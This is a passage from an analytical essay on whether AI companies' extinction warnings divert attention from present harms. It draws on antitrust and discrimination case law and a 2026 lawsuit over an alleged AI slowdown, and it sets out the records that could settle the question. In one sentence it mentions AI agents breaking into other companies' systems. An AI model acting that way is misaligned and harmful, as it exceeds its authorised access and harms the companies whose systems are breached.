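Diversion has become more likely, but it remains less likely than commercial self-interest. A critic who compared it only with sincere fear would have divided 0.12 by 0.17 and put the probability of diversion at 71 percent. Critics in the press often make this mistake when they treat any sign that a company is selfish as a sign that it is diverting attention.

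The calculation also requires that no two explanations can both be true, but an executive can sincerely fear AI and still use warnings about it to divert attention. One solution is to add the mixture as a separate explanation, such as "sincere fear, with some warnings timed to bury bad news". This makes the table longer, but evidence of sincerity then no longer counts automatically against diversion.

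Another danger is changing an explanation each time the evidence contradicts it. If no memo turns up, perhaps the executives arranged everything by phone. If Meta opposed talk of extinction, perhaps it was left out of the plan. If Altman stopped mentioning extinction in 2024, perhaps the tactic had changed. Any of these could be true, but TASO advises that the more someone modifies a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to find and test new predictions. For example, if the tactic changed in 2024, there should be some record of people discussing why the old one no longer worked.

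### How courts infer an agreement

Judges in antitrust cases can't wait for a confession either. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but competitors seldom write these agreements down. Plaintiffs often have little evidence except that several companies did the same thing at about the same time.

In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet subscribers in this position accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territory. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the companies' parallel conduct was not enough even to start a case, because each company could have had its own reasons for not competing in the others' territory. Plaintiffs must place the conduct in a context that "raises a suggestion of a preceding agreement", according to the ruling as quoted in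 vLex's *U.S. Supreme Court Raises The Pleading Standard For Antitrust Conspiracies*.

Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let a case proceed against twelve makers of containerboard, which is used in cardboard boxes. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), the buyers alleged that the twelve controlled at least 85 percent of the market, had broken antitrust law before, and had many chances to collude at trade association meetings. The judge gave particular weight to the allegation that the companies raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an industry price increase.

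Two days earlier a judge in New York had dismissed a case about chemicals added to concrete. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) explains that the buyers described talks between French executives about prices in Europe, but nothing tying those talks to US prices. The leaked material on OpenAI has a similar gap. The 2017 "countries plan", if the New Yorker described it correctly, was meant to exploit governments' fear of AI, but nothing ties it to copyright or deepfakes in 2023.

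Plaintiffs face a harder test after both sides have exchanged documents. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), two American television makers accused 21 Japanese companies of conspiring for two decades to drive American firms out of business by selling televisions at a loss in the United States. The court ruled 5–4 that plaintiffs seeking damages need evidence "that tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies acted independently. It added that claims that make no economic sense need more persuasive evidence than others, which amounts to treating them as unlikely from the start.

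The majority doubted the conspiracy partly because it would have required large, certain losses in return for uncertain gains. The majority also thought that two decades without success were strong evidence that no conspiracy existed.

Both arguments apply to AI companies, though less strongly. A company that talks about extinction to avoid rules on deepfakes risks stricter rules, so the gains are uncertain. But signing the extinction statement required almost no sacrifice at the time, unlike selling televisions at a loss for years. Attention to present harms hasn't generally fallen, which counts slightly against there having been a plan, but three and a half years is short compared with two decades.

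The court also worried that mistakenly punishing innocent price cuts would discourage companies from lowering prices, which antitrust law is meant to encourage. Similarly, if the public treated every warning from an AI company as a trick, employees who discovered a real danger would have less reason to report it.

### How courts infer a purpose

Plus factors help to show that companies made an agreement, but a single company can deliberately divert attention without telling anyone. Several companies can also sign a statement together for honest reasons. In discrimination cases, courts look for purpose rather than an agreement.

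In Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), the Supreme Court listed several kinds of evidence that could reveal a discriminatory purpose behind an official decision. The case concerned a largely white Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The table adapts the court's list to a company accused of diverting public attention from AI's harms.

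| Factor | In a discrimination case | For an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The decision hurts one race more than others | Warnings reduced attention to a harm |
| Historical background | Earlier decisions had a discriminatory purpose | The company has run covert campaigns before |
| Sequence of events | Officials changed the rules after learning who would benefit | Executives decided to speak just after bad news arrived |
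| Departure from usual procedure | Officials skipped a normal hearing | The press office skipped its normal legal review |
| Departure from usual policy | The decision ignored things officials normally consider important | The company stressed catastrophe to one committee and safety to everyone else |
| Statements by decision-makers | Minutes, reports and testimony | Emails, briefing notes and testimony |

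The court said that unequal impact is rarely enough by itself, unless the pattern is so stark that nothing but race could explain it. The village won. It had long zoned the land for single-family houses, and its officials had followed their usual procedure.

OpenAI's behaviour partly fits the fifth factor, since it reassured the EU about GPT-3 eight months before its chief executive signed the extinction statement. But it released GPT-4 in between, which could explain the change without any wish to hide a harm.

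The decision also offers a sensible way to deal with mixed motives. A plaintiff has to prove only that discrimination helped to motivate the officials, even if it was not their main purpose. The officials can then try to show that they would have decided the same way without that motive. Similarly, an AI executive accused of diversion could answer the charge by showing that he would have given the same warning in the same place if his company had caused no harm.

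### The subscribers' lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the result a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that customers pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, and they seek to represent other subscribers nationwide.

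The complaint in Buist v. Anthropic alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the filing contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

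Even the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control AI safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons and that companies may ask the government for regulation. They object to competitors deciding together.

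The complaint contains several facts that could serve as plus factors:

- **Opportunity.** The plaintiffs say that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.
- **Conduct that makes sense only if others join in.** In July, executives from the same three companies had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone loses customers, so if all of them slowed down, a court might infer that they had promised each other to do it.
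- **Awareness of legal risk.** Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that both men knew they were coordinating.

The last of these is weaker than it looks. Price-fixers don't usually say in public that they need permission, and a person who asks publicly whether something is legal may just want to obey the law.

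The defendants also have an obvious independent explanation. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and Coxon had just said publicly that his employer's work might kill everyone, so each chief executive had reason to say something reassuring whatever the others did. Another problem for the plaintiffs is that, as they concede, any slowdown hasn't yet affected the products they pay for. The alleged parallel conduct is also mostly talk, whereas the companies in Twombly and the containerboard case had at least acted alike.

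The plaintiffs' best reply is that they don't need to infer an agreement. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let students proceed with a suit against 32 private colleges over early admissions. National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* reports that the judge treated a joint statement by some of the colleges as direct evidence of an agreement. But in that statement the colleges promised to honour commitments students made to one another's schools. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, which is not the same as promising to slow down. He also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators with "employee-like access", but that doesn't necessarily slow anything.

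The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No reported ruling had decided whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed or whether the four subscribers could represent others. As of early October, the first case conference was scheduled for 23 December.

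Even a complete victory for the subscribers would not show that anyone diverted attention from present harms, because the companies could have agreed to slow down out of real fear and still have broken the law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, so a sincere fear of competition is a poor defence. The suit matters to the accusation mainly for the documents it could uncover.

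### Records that would tell the explanations apart

A company that wants to shift public attention will usually have to tell someone what to say, and its instructions should differ depending on its purpose. The table shows what each explanation predicts. It leaves out opportunistic use of an existing story, because its predictions depend on why the executive used the story.

| Kind of evidence | Deliberate diversion | Sincere fear | Hype | Regulatory capture | Journalists' choices |
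|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications plans | A named harm, with advice to discuss extinction instead | Ways to explain the danger and reduce it | Investors, customers and recruits as the audience | Support for rules that burden competitors | Plans about products, with extinction only in answers to likely questions |
| Briefs to public relations agencies | Requests for less coverage of a harm | Requests for accurate coverage of the danger | Requests for stories about how powerful the product is | Requests for letters and articles backing a bill | No requests for stories about extinction |
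| Message testing | Measures of whether concern about a harm falls | Measures of whether people understand the danger | Measures of interest in buying or investing | Measures of support for a rule | Little testing of messages about extinction |
| Lobbying notes | Extinction raised when officials ask about a harm | Extinction raised whatever officials ask about | Emphasis on the company's technical lead | Extinction tied to licences or costly tests | Extinction raised mainly by officials who read about it |
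| Insider testimony | Staff told to change the subject | Leaders as worried in private as in public | Leaders pleased when warnings attract money | Leaders discussing which competitors a rule would hurt | Executives irritated by questions about extinction |
| Statements when no harm is in the news | Fewer warnings | As many warnings as usual | More warnings before the company raises money | More warnings before votes on its preferred rules | Warnings mostly in answer to reporters |

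Communications plans are the most direct evidence, provided that the people who wrote them had some influence. A plan from the week before the Senate hearing of May 2023 would be more useful than one from an ordinary month, because senators were certain to ask about several subjects and someone must have prepared Altman to answer. If his notes recommended short answers on copyright and long ones on catastrophe, a researcher would still need to find out why, because lawyers often advise short answers on anything that might end up in court.

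A company may be more candid in an agency brief than in its internal papers, because an outside contractor needs clear instructions. The consultants' emails about TikTok show how specific such messages can be. Agencies also work for many clients and their employees change jobs, so more people could reveal a brief. A company that expects trouble can give instructions orally, but the agency will still send invoices and progress reports describing its work.

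The questions a company asks in message testing can reveal what it wants. Suppose it commissions an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, in which some people read about extinction and then rate their concern about copyright. A company hoping to divert attention would want that concern to fall, but an honest company might run the same test because it feared doing damage. Its next actions would therefore be better evidence of its intent. If it found that extinction warnings made people care less about artists' complaints and then issued more warnings, it would be hard to believe that the loss of attention was incidental. But Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, so a company that tested this tactic properly might well have concluded that it didn't work.

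Officials keep their own notes of lobbying meetings. Companies can't edit these notes, and the public can sometimes obtain them through freedom of information requests. The European Commission's records of its meetings with OpenAI became public this way. A researcher could collect notes from many such meetings and compare the meetings where an official asked about a present harm with the meetings where nobody did. If companies brought up extinction much more often when an official had asked about a present harm, that would be good evidence of diversion. If they brought it up equally often in both kinds of meeting, that would suggest it was part of their usual presentation.

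The most useful insiders would be the people who prepare executives for interviews and hearings, such as speechwriters, lobbyists and heads of communications. Most of the employees who have spoken publicly so far were safety researchers, who know their colleagues' fears well but may know very little about press strategy. Sworn testimony would be better than an interview, and notes written at the time would be better than either, because a former employee can easily reinterpret an innocent meeting years later.

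Anyone can already examine what companies say when no harm is in the news, and the best way is a study of timing planned in advance. But a company that gets constant bad news has few weeks without any, so it might be more practical to compare weeks with a lot of bad news to weeks with little.

### Findings that would count against diversion

Some documents would be evidence against the accusation. One would be legal advice from May 2023 warning an executive that signing the extinction statement would bring more scrutiny of the company's existing products. If he signed anyway, he probably wasn't trying to avoid that scrutiny. Another would be a draft showing that a company asked the nonprofit that published the statement to mention discrimination or deepfakes, and that the nonprofit refused.

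A company's complete plan for responding to the copyright suits would also be useful evidence. If the plan covered licensing deals, court arguments and press interviews in detail but never mentioned extinction, it would be difficult to argue that talk of extinction was the company's main way of avoiding the subject. The same would be true if the plan was for executives to avoid talking about extinction because it made the company look reckless.

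The case for diversion would also be weaker if executives had warned of extinction in private when they had nothing to gain, such as in conversations with relatives or old friends. Private warnings to employees are less convincing, since a company may want its staff to believe that their work is important. Neither kind of warning would rule out diversion, because an executive who feared extinction in private could still have talked about it in public to change the subject.

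### Which lawsuits could produce the records

The subscribers' suit is the most promising of these cases because it concerns what the companies said about catastrophic risk and why they said it at the same time. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs will probably ask for drafts of Amodei's essay, the working group's papers and messages among the four chief executives. These could show whether anyone mentioned data centres or copyright while planning the September statements. But they would mostly date from 2026, and the plaintiffs would have little reason to ask about the 2023 extinction statement. A judge might also limit questions about motive if the executives' sincerity doesn't affect whether an agreement was legal.

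Copyright suits are more likely to show what the companies knew about a present harm. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 28 August, accuses Anthropic of downloading pirated copies of songs and names Amodei and a colleague, Mann, as defendants. That gives the publishers a reason to ask for Amodei's messages, including any from the two weeks between the complaint and his essay. The publishers would be entitled only to messages relevant to piracy, but a message that connected the lawsuit with the essay would be relevant and extremely damaging.

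Such suits do expose things companies would have preferred to keep private. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from lawyers for authors who had sued Anthropic, says their case first revealed that the company had acquired books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each work covered by the settlement. But a settlement usually ends the exchange of documents and avoids a trial at which more of them would become public. The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft could also end in a settlement.

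Lawyer-client confidentiality will hide some of the most relevant material in any of these cases. A company facing a copyright suit discusses with its lawyers what to say in public, and courts usually protect those conversations. The tobacco lawyers' role in choosing research stayed private for decades, until leaks and official investigations revealed it.

A lawsuit accusing an AI company of misleading the public about its products would come closest to producing the documents needed to settle the question. The plaintiffs would have to examine how the company chose which dangers to discuss and which to leave out, so its communications plans, agency briefs and message tests would be central to the case.
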